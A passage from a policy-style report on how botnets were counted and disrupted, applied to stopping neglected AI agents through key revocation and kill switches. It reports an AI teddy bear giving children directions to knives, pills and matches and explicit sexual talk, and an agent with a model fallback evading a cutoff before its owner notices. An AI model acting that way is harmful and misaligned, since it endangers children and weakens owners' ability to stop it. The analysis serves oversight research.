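Several other organisations have published counts that can seem to contradict one another because they cover different botnets. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco) estimates the size of Aisuru alone, and Akamai, which also defends websites, later gave the same range for Aisuru and Kimwolf together. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) counts those two and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, which an international police operation disrupted that March. NETSCOUT's *DDoS-Capable Botnets* and Nokia's *One year later* (2026) try to cover every botnet that can flood a target with traffic.

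| Source | What it counted | When | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoachimik and Pacheco | Infected hosts in Aisuru | July–September 2025 | 1–4 million |
| XLab | Devices in Kimwolf, judged from addresses | December 2025 | Over 1.8 million |
| SecurityWeek, from Synthient | Devices in Kimwolf | Soon after XLab's report | Over 2 million |
| Akamai | Devices in Aisuru and Kimwolf | 2025–26 | 1–4 million |
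| U.S. Justice Department | Devices in four botnets | March 2026 | Over 3 million |
| NETSCOUT | Distinct botnet members it identified | January–June 2026 | 819,435 |
| Nokia | Devices active in attack botnets on a given day | June 2026 | 8–9 million |

Part of the confusion comes from counting devices by IP address. A device whose address changes looks like several devices, as happened with Mirai. Devices behind a home router share one public address, so a house with three infected TV boxes counts once. These errors may not cancel out. XLab's figure of 1.8 million is therefore a sensible estimate but not a strict minimum, since some boxes may have changed address during the day.

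Home routers also limit which survey methods work. In slides from a security conference, Nokia (2026) contrasts older botnets, made up of cameras and routers that faced the internet directly and could be found by a scan, with newer ones made up of TV boxes and phone apps behind home routers. The newer ones mostly make outgoing connections, so a scan from outside misses them. Counting them requires either running a server that the devices contact or watching the traffic as it leaves an internet provider's network.

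XLab found that Aisuru and Kimwolf had spread to the same batch of devices between September and November 2025, so adding the sizes of the two botnets together counts some devices twice. This overlap is one way the range of 1 to 4 million could be right both for Aisuru alone and for the two combined. The range is also so wide that it would be hard to disprove.

The largest disagreement is between NETSCOUT and Nokia. NETSCOUT's total for six months is about a tenth of Nokia's count for one day, though it ought to be larger. This is probably because the companies see different networks and have different rules for what belongs to a botnet. Nokia describes its numbers as estimates for a moment in a fast-changing environment, and they have changed quickly. The company puts the daily count a year earlier at about 1 million, and its conference slides give 5 million. ITPro's *Critical networks face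 unprecedented threat as DDoS attacks are getting shorter* cites a far larger Nokia estimate, based on a still looser definition, that around 100 million home devices are compromised in some way.

Many of the companies that publish these numbers, including Nokia, Akamai, Cloudflare and NETSCOUT, sell protection against attacks, so they profit from large numbers. Sellers of hijacked connections exaggerate more openly. According to iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem*, IPIDEA, a company that rented out other people's home internet connections, advertised nearly 900,000 in Australia and almost 150,000 in New Zealand. A researcher who monitored it saw 50,902 addresses across both countries in a week, about a twentieth of the advertised number.

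The best-supported figure for Kimwolf is about 2 million devices at the end of 2025, because XLab published its daily counts and reasoning, and Synthient arrived at nearly the same number. The Justice Department's figure of 3 million for four botnets is consistent with that, although its announcement does not include a counting method. The totals for all botnets are too uncertain to state more precisely than "millions".

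### Devices sold already infected

Criminals install malicious software on some devices before the buyer first switches them on. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) describes a botnet of over 10 million such devices, many of them internet-connected TVs. They ran the free, open-source version of Android, without the protections that Google adds to certified products. BadBox 2.0 is several times larger than the four botnets in the Justice Department's count, but the criminals used it mainly for advertising fraud, so a survey that looks only for devices attacking websites could miss most of it.

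Krebs on Security (2026) reports that a botnet called Popa had used millions of consumer TV boxes to relay other people's internet traffic for four years.

Unlike the five-dollar board, which earns its maker nothing after the sale, some cheap streaming boxes can keep making money for whoever installed their hidden software. Nokia describes boxes that cost $30 and join a relay network as soon as the owner plugs them in. Customers of such networks pay up to $95 to rent an American home internet address for two weeks. At that price, a box could earn more than its purchase price within days, which gives the installer a strong reason to keep the software running.

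Updates don't fix the problem when the manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain, caused it, because any new version comes from the same people. A householder who follows the usual advice, changing the password and installing every update, would still own an infected box.

This matters for agents that people buy ready-made in a finished gadget, because the buyer has to trust the seller. Even if the gadget does its job well, that doesn't show what else it does. Someone who loads published firmware onto a bare board can instead read the code first, or rely on others who have read it.

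### From cameras to agents

None of these surveys counted agents, so the share of agents running on cheap hardware can't be calculated from their figures. Their methods would not easily produce such a count either. A network telescope records devices that contact addresses at random, and an internet scan finds machines that accept connections from outside, but a board running MimiClaw behind a home router does neither.

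A scan for exposed agent software would therefore mostly find agents on rented servers and ordinary computers whose owners had left a control page open. A scan for self-hosted models would find the computer that runs the model, not the board in the greenhouse that sends it queries. Someone would still have to identify the hardware of the machines found, and the Mirai study did that for fewer than a third of the responses it collected.

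A model provider that searched its requests for agents on cheap boards could not reliably count the devices by counting access keys. A hobbyist can use the same key on ten boards or give one board a new key every month. Counts based on network addresses have the same problem.

The figures don't measure what proportion of owners are careless, because botnet studies start from devices that are already compromised. If ITPro is right that Nokia's 100 million compromised devices are 4% of the world total, the other 96% are not compromised, even by the broadest definition available. Kimwolf doesn't show that most greenhouse boards will end up in a botnet, because a microcontroller runs neither Android nor Linux, and software written for a TV box would not start on it.

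One finding that does carry over to AI agents is that a device can misbehave for months or years without its owner noticing. This happened with Mirai's cameras and with Kimwolf's and Popa's TV boxes, across many countries and manufacturers, and it had little to do with the kind of chip inside. The devices still did their jobs, which was what their owners looked at. A hobbyist who built the board and receives its chat messages will probably watch it more closely than someone who bought a TV box, at least for the first few months.

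In another respect, agents are harder to detect. Researchers discovered these botnets because the devices attacked or defrauded other people, who had the reason and the means to investigate. An agent that runs a heater through July raises only its owner's electricity bill. It doesn't take down a website or send messages that a network telescope would record, and the provider sees well-formed requests from a paying customer.

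A survey of agents would therefore have to start with the people who installed them. Researchers could recruit a few hundred owners when they set up a board, then ask them a year later whether it was still running, which version it had, and when anyone had last checked it. The survey would cover far fewer than 3 million devices, but it would give proportions, such as the share of boards still running after a year, which can't be calculated from any of the botnet counts.

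## What happened when authorities and others tried to stop botnets

Outsiders have several times halted large numbers of neglected devices that belonged to other people. Usually they seized the computers controlling the devices, but some also deleted the malicious software, and one person destroyed the devices. Each attempt happened once, with no comparison group, so nobody can be sure what the botnet would have done otherwise. The cases also differ in who approved the action and what stayed on the device, both of which matter for overseeing AI agents.

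### Seizing the command servers

Most hijacked devices contact a command server for instructions, so anyone who takes over the server or its domain name can cut off a million devices from the botnet's operator without accessing the devices themselves.

On 19 March 2026, US, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which together controlled over three million devices. According to the U.S. Justice Department, Defense Department investigators used warrants to seize US-registered domain names, rented servers and other equipment. The botnets had attacked addresses on the Defense Department's own network.

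DW's *Germany* (2026) reports that Canadian and German investigators identified two suspected administrators, carried out searches in both countries and seized storage devices and cryptocurrency. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man in May on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf. He faces charges in Canada and the United States.

The Justice Department's announcement does not mention cleaning the devices. The malicious software remained on them, along with the weaknesses that had let it in.

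Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* (2026) provides an unusually good record of what followed, because the security company was already logging Aisuru's attack orders when the seizure happened. In the three weeks before, it recorded about 1,559 orders a day. The daily count then fell from 686 to zero overnight, and Bitsight saw no more orders until 15 April. After it returned, the botnet averaged 521 a day, a third of its former rate, with repeated breaks of several days.

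The count of zero may be too low, because Bitsight lost contact with the botnet's servers and may have missed some orders before finding them again through a newer version of the malicious software. The operators were certainly busy in the week of 24 March, when Bitsight counted 123 new server addresses, apparently replacements that didn't last. After the recovery, the botnet depended on roughly one server at a time.

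By the summer, Bitsight was no longer seeing attack orders from Aisuru, but at the end of June its operators began using the remaining devices to recruit more. Kimwolf had been doing the same since at least 5 June, about two weeks after the arrest in Ottawa, so the arrest evidently did not shut it down. Because the police searched the suspects' premises as part of the same operation, nobody can say how much of Aisuru's decline came from losing servers and how much from its operators being frightened.

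The operation's success also depended partly on a Russian registrar outside its reach, which suspended Aisuru's main domain name at around the time of the seizure. The name ended in .su, which a Russian-run registry manages. Aisuru later sent 215 attack orders against another company in the registrar's corporate group. Bitsight calls the timing notable, but the timing does not prove that the attacks were revenge.

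Before the seizure, Lumen, a company that carries internet traffic over long distances, had tried to cut the same botnets off from their command servers. Its research team, Black Lotus Labs, looked for the servers, and Lumen refused to carry traffic to them. A network company can do this without a warrant. The method doesn't change anything on the infected devices, and traffic that crosses only other companies' networks still reaches the servers.

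CyberScoop reports that Lumen blocked more than 550 command-and-control servers for the AISURU and Kimwolf botnets, starting in early October 2025. According to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*, the operators restored service within hours of the first blocks, and Lumen kept blocking servers for four months, an average of four or five a day. Kimwolf had about 800,000 devices in mid-October and more than twice as many by December. The blocking may have slowed Kimwolf's growth but did not stop it.

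Once a device loses one controller, another can take it over. In August 2025, US authorities seized a botnet called Rapper Bot and arrested its alleged leader. Chris Formosa of Black Lotus Labs told CyberScoop that this success had cleared the way for Aisuru and Kimwolf. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes several newer botnets that copied Kimwolf's methods and competed for the same devices. Nokia's daily count of active devices was still in the millions in June 2026, three months after the joint operation. The security researcher Zach Edwards compares this cycle to a merry-go-round in CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*.

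Seizing a domain name works best when the malicious software has no other way to find its controller. In late summer 2026, the US government disrupted QScan and QTRouter, two espionage systems that the FBI linked to a private Chinese company. Uren (2026), in the legal site Lawfare, explains that the systems were open to seizure because their domain names were fixed in the software. Uren still expects China to keep building such networks because they are useful.

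The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) describes how US courts can order the forfeiture of domain names and issue injunctions against continuing fraud. In 2014, one such injunction required domain registries to redirect the GameOver Zeus botnet to a substitute server. Companies can also sue, as Microsoft did in 2020 when it obtained an order against the Trickbot botnet, relying partly on intellectual property law.

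### Cleaning private routers

Removing the malicious software is harder to justify, because it means entering a device whose owner has done nothing wrong. In the United States, it was also impractical until Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure was changed in 2016. The Justice Department had complained that a large botnet could require action in all 94 federal court districts, and that nobody could coordinate 94 warrants at once. According to the Congressional Research Service, one judge may now authorise a remote search in many districts if the investigation concerns a particular hacking offence and the affected computers "have been damaged without authorization" in five or more districts.

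The FBI used this rule in December 2023 against the KV botnet, a network that included hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices. Hackers working for the Chinese state sent their traffic through the routers to hide where it came from. Most of the routers were Cisco and NetGear models that their manufacturers no longer updated, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*.

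The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* (2023) sets out the plan. Agents would send a command to delete the KV software, and they would change a few settings to make reinfection harder. Only infected routers could receive the command. The agents would not install anything, copy the owners' files or messages, or remove any unrelated malicious software. They had tested the deletion on every Cisco and NetGear model they had found in the botnet, and it had not affected any legitimate function.

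In the affidavit, the FBI also argued that it could remotely seize control of innocent owners' routers because hackers had used them to commit crimes. It cited *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision that allowed police to search property for evidence of a crime even if they did not suspect its owner. The judge signed the warrant on 6 December.

The FBI asked to delay telling the owners for up to 60 days because the hackers might find out. The government announced the operation on 31 January 2024, 56 days after the warrant. The FBI often had no contact details for the owners, so it asked their internet providers to pass on the notice.

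The KV software was stored only in the router's working memory, so a restart would have removed it even without the FBI. But a restart also removed the FBI's protective settings, leaving the router as easy to infect as before. The U.S. Department of Justice urged owners to replace the routers.

The hackers reacted within days. Lumen's *KV-botnet* reports that they contacted 3,045 devices in a burst between 8 and 11 December, including about a third of all NetGear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet. They kept contacting 630 of the devices over several days, from which Lumen calculates a reinfection rate of about 21%. That is a generous estimate, since repeated contact could also mean that earlier attempts had failed. Lumen then blocked the hackers' replacement servers, found no new ones in January, and concluded that the main part of the botnet was no longer working.

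But SecurityWeek reported later in 2024 that the security company SecurityScorecard had seen the botnet return, using the same core infrastructure. The two companies may have been looking at different parts of it. The FBI had apparently concentrated on the main part and left alone a second group of devices, called JDY, which the hackers used to look for targets. JDY shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650 by mid-January 2024 but never disappeared.

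According to Lumen's *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*, JDY had over 1,500 devices again by June 2026. That is roughly its original size. Lumen describes it as more than doubling since the government's operation, which is true if counted from the lowest point. Its mix of devices has changed more, from two Cisco router models to products from at least seven manufacturers.

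A newer operation seems to have made a longer-lasting repair. Russian military intelligence had changed the settings on thousands of TP-Link routers around the world so that some of their owners' traffic went through Russian servers. In April 2026, the FBI announced that, with a court's permission, it had reset the compromised routers in the United States and blocked the hackers' means of access. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* says that owners can reverse the FBI's changes with a factory reset or through the router's settings page. It doesn't mention an ordinary restart as a way to reverse them, so the repair probably survives a power cut.

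The FBI can sometimes disrupt a botnet without entering every infected device. In Cyclops Blink, a botnet the US government attributed to Russian military intelligence, a small layer of hijacked devices controlled thousands of others. The FBI removed the malware only from the controlling devices, which was less intrusive but left the thousands of others infected.

### Mozi's off command

Mozi, a botnet that appeared in 2019, seems to have been shut down through its own update system. It had infected over 1.5 million cameras, routers and similar devices, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. In August 2023, the Slovak security company ESET noticed that Mozi's activity had dropped sharply in India. A week later it dropped in China.

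ESET's *Who killed Mozi?* traces the drop to an update, which the company's researchers found on 27 September, that replaced the malware with a disabled copy of itself. In Dark Reading's *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet*, ESET researcher Ivan Bešina explains that the copy could still persist on the device and configure its firewall, but had no networking features. Owners therefore still had a stranger's program on their devices, though it was mostly harmless.

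Nobody knows who sent the update. Few people could have done so, because the sender had the correct private key (the secret code that proves an update is genuine) and the update closely resembled Mozi's original source code. ESET's *Infamous IoT botnet Mozi taken down via a kill switch* (2023) suggests either Mozi's creator or the Chinese police, who might have persuaded or forced the creator to help. China had arrested the people behind Mozi in 2021, which makes the second explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. The drop in one country and then the other suggests that somebody planned the shutdown, which fits either explanation.

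The legal basis is unknown for the same reason. If the creator acted alone, the update was another unauthorised change to other people's property. If Chinese police sent it, they also changed devices in India, where they have no authority. Few owners are likely to have complained, but the sender could have used the same key to send them a much more harmful update.

Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen (2026) found in *MoZombie* that the Mozi botnet was still active more than two years after news reports treated it as dead. Infected devices continued to exchange messages, look for new victims and spread the software, although nobody was maintaining the botnet. They could spread it without instructions, so removing the operators did not stop them. An off command has to reach every copy, because any it misses can multiply.

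### BrickerBot

In April 2017, a few months after Mirai's peak, the security company Radware identified BrickerBot, a program that broke into poorly protected devices and damaged them so that they stopped working. An anonymous programmer called Janit0r took responsibility and described the destruction as a public service because disabled devices could not be used in attacks. Janit0r first claimed to have disabled over two million devices, then more than ten million on retiring that December. Nobody has confirmed either number.

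That April, customers of Sierra Tel, a small telephone company in California, lost their internet connections when malicious software disabled their modems. Some also lost telephone service. Sierra Tel ran short of replacement modems and needed nearly two weeks to restore everyone's service. Janit0r said that BrickerBot had been active on the network, although other malicious software may have contributed.

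Janit0r had no authority from a court, a manufacturer or the owners. US law makes it a crime to intentionally damage an internet-connected computer without authorisation, and the wording of the offence contains no exception for good motives. The FBI was investigating the same offence when it cleaned the KV routers, and it quotes the wording in its affidavit.

Destroying a device had one advantage over the court-approved methods, since a restart could not undo it. But it removed the device's ordinary function along with the danger. An owner whose camera stopped working without explanation might well have bought another of the same model, with the same default password. Someone who relied on a destroyed modem to call a doctor was much worse off than if it had stayed in a botnet.

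### Sality

Sality infected ordinary computers, not cameras or routers, so it is weaker evidence about cheap hardware than the other cases. It is still relevant because the infected machines passed orders directly to one another, so there was no central server to seize. Its operator had been running it since 2003 and used it partly to steal cryptocurrency.

On 31 August 2026, the US security company CrowdStrike worked with the FBI and other agencies to disrupt the Sality botnet. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes the main step as a peer-to-peer sinkhole. A sinkhole is a harmless server that receives a botnet's traffic in place of the criminals. US authorities also seized domain names linked to Sality, and Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against other Sality domains in Europe.

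The department's announcement does not give the legal basis for the sinkhole itself. In an earlier operation against Kelihos, another botnet without a central server, the government obtained warrants under Rule 41. The Congressional Research Service explains that the FBI sent new routing information through the network, after which the infected computers stopped their malicious activity and communicated only with the FBI's server. The FBI needed a judge's approval because the operation changed how privately owned computers behaved, even though it removed nothing from them.

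Sality's software likewise remained on its victims' machines. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, is working with internet companies to identify the owners and help them clean up. The U.S. Department of Justice did not say how many computers were infected or what share of them the sinkhole had captured. Three months is also too short to judge the result, because Mozi appeared defunct at a similar stage.

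### Which parts of an agent would stop

Cutting a device off from its controller stops only the behaviour that depends on that connection. The Aisuru software keeps a connection open and waits for an order to attack, so without a server there are no attacks. Mozi's devices, however, needed no orders to spread, and they went on spreading.

An agent depends on different connections than a botnet does. Blocking Telegram, the agent's closest equivalent to a command server, would stop the greenhouse owner from sending a new instruction, but the saved instruction would remain in effect.

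A remote-model agent needs its model in each cycle. If the provider refused the access key, MimiClaw could keep waking up but could not decide anything. WireClaw's stored rules would keep running, and a board with a local model would be unaffected. An outsider who copied the March 2026 operation would interrupt very little in the last two designs.

The model provider is also a different kind of target from a command server. A court can seize a criminal's server without harming anyone else, but it could hardly seize a provider's servers, which millions of lawful customers use, to stop one heater. But the provider has a known address and can cut off a single customer on request, which no botnet operator would do. An agent that reaches a remote model through a single key has one obvious point where it can be cut off, whereas Lumen had to find over 550 servers one after another.

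That advantage shrinks if the agent can switch to a second model. Kimwolf's operators took hours to recover from Lumen's first blocks, and Aisuru's took nearly four weeks after the seizure. An agent with a working fallback, like the one Zhan and colleagues tested, can change models by itself before its owner notices. Stopping it would require both providers or the owner to act.

The table below applies each method to the greenhouse.

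| Method | What it stopped in the botnet | Nearest equivalent for the greenhouse agent | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing or blocking servers | New orders, for hours or weeks | The provider refuses the access key | The heater, in its last setting; stored rules |
| Deleting the software | The botnet's use of the device, until reinfection | Someone removes the agent's firmware remotely | The heater, if the relay stays closed |
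| Signed off command | Networking on most devices | A genuine update ends the agent's loop | Any board that never fetches the update |
| Destroying the device | Everything | The same | The heater, if the relay fails in the "on" position |
| Redirecting a network without a centre | Orders passed between infected computers | Someone blocks messages between boards | Each board's own task |

The heater example appears so often because a heater can stay on after the agent controlling it has stopped. A botnet's harm usually consists of traffic, which ends when the device stops sending it. Stopping the agent and making the greenhouse safe are therefore separate tasks, and none of the operations against botnets had to do the second.

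### When the owner wants the agent to run

Every court-approved cleaning depended on the owner not having agreed to the malicious software. Rule 41's special provision requires computers that someone has damaged without authorisation. A greenhouse owner who installs MimiClaw has authorised it, so the board is not damaged in this sense, even if the owner gives the agent bad instructions. The provision would not obviously apply even if the agent started to harm other people's computers, because the damage would be on their machines and not on the owner's board. Police could still ask for an ordinary warrant in the district where the board was, or prosecutors could seek an injunction if there was fraud. Both require a suspected offence, and running an agent that heats an empty shed through July is not one.

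Hijacked agents are a closer match to botnets. If a stranger gained control of the greenhouse board and made it attack websites, the owner would presumably want the intruder gone. If the same thing had happened in enough districts, the FBI could rely on the KV precedent.

An agency trying to remove an intruder's changes from AI agents remotely would have trouble deciding what to delete. The KV botnet's malware was a separate program, and only infected routers responded to the FBI's command. In an agent, the harmful part might be a sentence in the memory file or a rule the intruder added through chat, while the firmware would be identical to a healthy board's. An investigator would have to read the owner's private instructions to find the harmful one, whereas the FBI's affidavit in the KV case promised to collect no content.

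Testing would also be harder with agents. The FBI tested its deletion on each router model and could reasonably expect other routers of that model to respond the same way. A command that safely stops one agent's board might leave a pump running when sent to another board with the same chip and firmware.

A reversible remedy is also less effective when the owner wants to keep the software. The FBI stressed that router owners could undo its steps, which was a sensible protection because hardly anyone would want the KV software back. The owner of a working agent would want it back, and could reinstall the firmware by cable the same evening. A reversible remedy protects innocent people from official mistakes, but it won't stop an agent whose owner disagrees with the decision. Stopping that agent would require a court to act against the owner as well as the board.

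Many neglected boards will fall between these two cases. For example, an owner might have agreed to the agent three years ago and since forgotten it, and might be embarrassed or alarmed to learn that it still controls a heater. Somebody has to ask such owners whether they still want the agent. No botnet operation offers a precedent for this, because investigators could assume that the owners had never wanted the software.

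Contacting the owners of embedded agents may be easier than contacting router owners was. The FBI often did not know whose routers it had cleaned, so it had to go through internet companies. The provider of a remote-model agent usually has an email address, because somebody opened an account to get the access key, and could write to ask whether the owner still wants the board to run. This would not reach anyone who uses a local model, and some addresses will be out of date. But it needs no warrant, and it does not shut off equipment that people rely on, such as a heater in winter.

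## What happened when companies cut devices off or lost control of them

The provider of a remote-model agent can also stop it by revoking its access key, without getting a warrant or finding the board. Companies have already cut off talking toys and robots by refusing to serve a customer or by closing their own servers. A stranger also gained control of thousands of robot vacuums through their maker's systems. The evidence is mostly news reports and company statements, which sometimes contradict one another. All the devices in these cases were finished products made by companies.

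### After the provider refuses the key

Suppose the provider revokes the greenhouse owner's key at five past two in the morning, just after the heater came on.

1. Nothing changes at first. The provider does not contact the board, so the change has no effect until the board sends its next message a few minutes later.
2. The server checks the key, rejects it and returns an error. The model never runs.
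3. The firmware looks for the name of a tool in the reply and finds none. Depending on its code, it may try again, warn the owner or wait for the next cycle.
4. The heater stays on, as the last successful reply left it.
5. The board asks again every ten minutes and gets the same refusal, until it loses power or someone gives it a new key.

If the provider had revoked the key ten minutes earlier, the heater would have stayed off and the seedlings would have frozen. The provider could probably work out the heater's state from its copy of the last exchange, but someone would have to read that copy before revoking the key.

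When the provider stops an agent by cutting off its model, the owner also loses remote control. In MimiClaw, a Telegram message such as "turn the heater off" has no effect without the model.

WireClaw's stored rules would keep running after the provider revoked access. If the owner had set one rule to turn the greenhouse heater on below 8 degrees and another to turn it off above 12, the heater would still work as intended. A dangerous rule would also stay in force, and the owner could no longer ask the model to delete it. A time limit like the one in Animus would still switch the heater off.

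The same thing can happen to the board when a credit card expires, a prepaid balance runs out, or the provider retires the model that the firmware requests by name. These causes are probably much more common than revocation for bad behaviour, and nobody involved is considering the heaters that a board might control.

The refused requests could at least help providers detect neglected devices. A provider that receives the same rejected key every ten minutes for a month knows that a device is still on and that nobody is looking after it.

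### The FoloToy bear

OpenAI cut off a toy maker's access to its models in November 2025. FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that held conversations by sending a child's words to a language model. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, tested the bear for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. They bought four AI toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth couldn't stay online long enough to work.

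Kumma ran OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, and with that model it told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches. In conversations lasting up to an hour, it discussed sex in explicit detail and raised new sexual topics itself. Owners could choose a different model through a web page. When the researchers chose one from the French company Mistral, the bear explained step by step how to light a match.

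OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy could not have prevented the match instructions, because they came from Mistral's model. A parent whose bear lost GPT-4o could, in principle, have switched it to that model. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) nonetheless mentions the instructions when explaining why OpenAI suspended FoloToy.

OpenAI confirmed its suspension of FoloToy to PIRG within days of the report, which came out on 13 November. It told both PIRG and the press that FoloToy had violated its policies. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*, FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then suspended sales of all its products for a safety audit. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* describes the pause as a choice, not a regulatory requirement. That is probably accurate,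 though FoloToy had fewer options after losing its main supplier.

The bear soon went back on sale. FoloToy said it had completed "a full week of rigorous review", and on 27 November a reporter from the news agency AFP found Kumma on its website at the old price. What the bear was running by then is much less clear:

- Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025), which carried the AFP story, reports that FoloToy's website named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.
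- Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the choices on the bear's web page and inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension.
- In December, FoloToy's chief executive told NBC News that Kumma ran partly on GPT-5. An OpenAI spokesperson told NBC that FoloToy was still banned, according to *AI toys for kids* (2025), a blog post that quotes the NBC story.
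- In March 2026, PIRG found that FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, and OpenAI again said that the company's access remained revoked.

OpenAI probably did not restore FoloToy's access, since it twice denied doing so. In *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore gives three other explanations. FoloToy may have advertised a model it did not use, opened another account under a different name, or used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download, in which case the GPT-5.1 label would be false. FoloToy could also have bought access through a broker, as the greenhouse owner might. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, and OpenAI did not give one.

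A second account would have been easy to open. PIRG's researchers tried signing up as developers with several providers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what they planned to build and whether it was for children. The researchers built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking under 15 minutes on each.

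PIRG later retested the bear and found it "better behaved", as FoloToy quotes it. It is hard to say how much the suspension contributed, because the bad publicity and FoloToy's own changes came within the same few weeks. FoloToy says it tightened the rules in its own cloud system, which sits between the bear and whichever model it uses. That would have changed every connected bear at once, including those using other providers. In a February 2026 letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), two US senators were still asking FoloToy why the original safeguards had failed and how it had updated them.

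The case gives little reason to expect AI providers to notice problems themselves. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations, and it had access to the conversations, but it acted only after a few researchers had bought one bear, talked to it and published a report. Consumer groups test toys before every Christmas, but nobody does the same for AI devices in greenhouses.

### Moxie

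A provider or maker can also cut off a device that is working properly. The Pasadena company Embodied sold Moxie, a $799 talking robot designed particularly for autistic children. In December 2024 it told customers that it was closing and that every Moxie would stop working, probably within days (Axios, *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters*, 2024).

HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug Forcing Children To Deal With Loss* explains that the children's robot Moxie and KidFilter, its software for blocking unsuitable topics, both depended on language models in the cloud. Parents also needed an app to manage the robot's settings. When Embodied could no longer pay for its servers, the robot was physically undamaged but could not hold a conversation.

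The company blamed a funding round that had fallen through. It offered refunds only to people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days, Latin Times reports. AppleInsider instead blames the cost of running the cloud model. Both explanations may be right, because the company has to pay for years to run a robot that a family buys once and uses every day. Newer toy makers have tried to avoid this problem by charging subscriptions. All three toys that Murray and colleagues fully tested had a paid subscription or were about to get one. FoloToy's was $4.90 a month and a rival's was $14.99.

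Owners wanted to keep their Moxie robots. Some posted videos of their last conversations with them. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes one in which the owner tells Moxie "I love you" and it replies in kind. Embodied responded with OpenMoxie, software that lets owners run the robot from home without the company's servers.

In its letter to owners, *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied said it was critical to install the latest over-the-air update before the servers closed, by 30 January at the latest. The servers lasted longer than the few days Embodied had first predicted, which gave families time to prepare. But any robot that stayed in storage that January probably missed the update.

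OpenMoxie restored the robot but removed most of the outside oversight. Before the closure, a company ran Moxie's servers, filtered its conversations and could repair its software. According to Robots-Blog's *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied offered no guarantee that OpenMoxie was secure and no further updates or technical support, and it left all responsibility for using it with the owner. Afterwards, a Moxie running OpenMoxie was much more like the greenhouse board, which depends on one private owner to keep it safe. Moxie's owners were probably right to prefer that to a robot that no longer worked.

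### The DJI Romo

In February 2026, news outlets reported that a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, had accidentally gained access to nearly 7,000 robot vacuums in 24 countries while trying to steer a new DJI Romo with a games controller. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* that he could also access the vacuums' cameras and microphones and floor plans of people's homes. Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant, but the vacuums were not language-model agents. The incident is still evidence about central control of devices, whatever software they run.

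One weakness affected so many homes because the vacuums all relied on the same DJI servers. It also affected some of DJI's power stations, which are large portable batteries, according to DroneDJ (2026). Choosing a strong password and keeping the vacuum fully updated would not have made an owner any safer, because the fault was in a system the owner could not inspect.

The arrangement also let DJI repair the flaws quickly. It deployed a fix in early February, and owners did not have to do anything. The company says it had found the problem itself in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported at first that some of the flaws remained after this fix. Even so, most of the cameras in the Mirai botnet could not be repaired this quickly.

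Azdoufal reported the flaw and did not misuse it, and DJI says it found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data. A less honest person could have done a great deal of harm in the same few days. Quick central repair protects owners only if the first person to find a flaw reports it instead of exploiting it.

Central records create a similar risk even when nobody can control the device. Miko, another maker of AI toys, left thousands of its toys' replies to children in a publicly accessible dataset, often with names and details of the conversations. According to *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, the company removed the dataset after receiving a letter from two senators. A fire investigator would want this kind of record from the greenhouse agent's provider, but the longer companies keep such records, the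 more data could leak.

DJI has since announced a partial alternative, a "Local Data Mode" due on its next vacuum, the Romo 2, in the last quarter of 2026. The mode cuts the DJI app's connection to the internet so that photos and videos from the vacuum do not reach outside servers, according to Engadget's *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy*. Owners may have to turn the mode off to receive a repair.

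### Commercial kill switches

Some companies now sell products that revoke an agent's access. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, calls its version Agent Kill Switch, and a proposed law, the AI Kill Switch Act, uses the same phrase. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a person can use MuleSoft's product to halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials (keys, passwords and similar permissions) that the agent needs to continue.

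Being able to choose how many agents to stop is useful because a business with 200 agents can stop the one that is misbehaving and leave the other 199 running. If a provider cancelled a key that all the agents shared, all 200 would stop.

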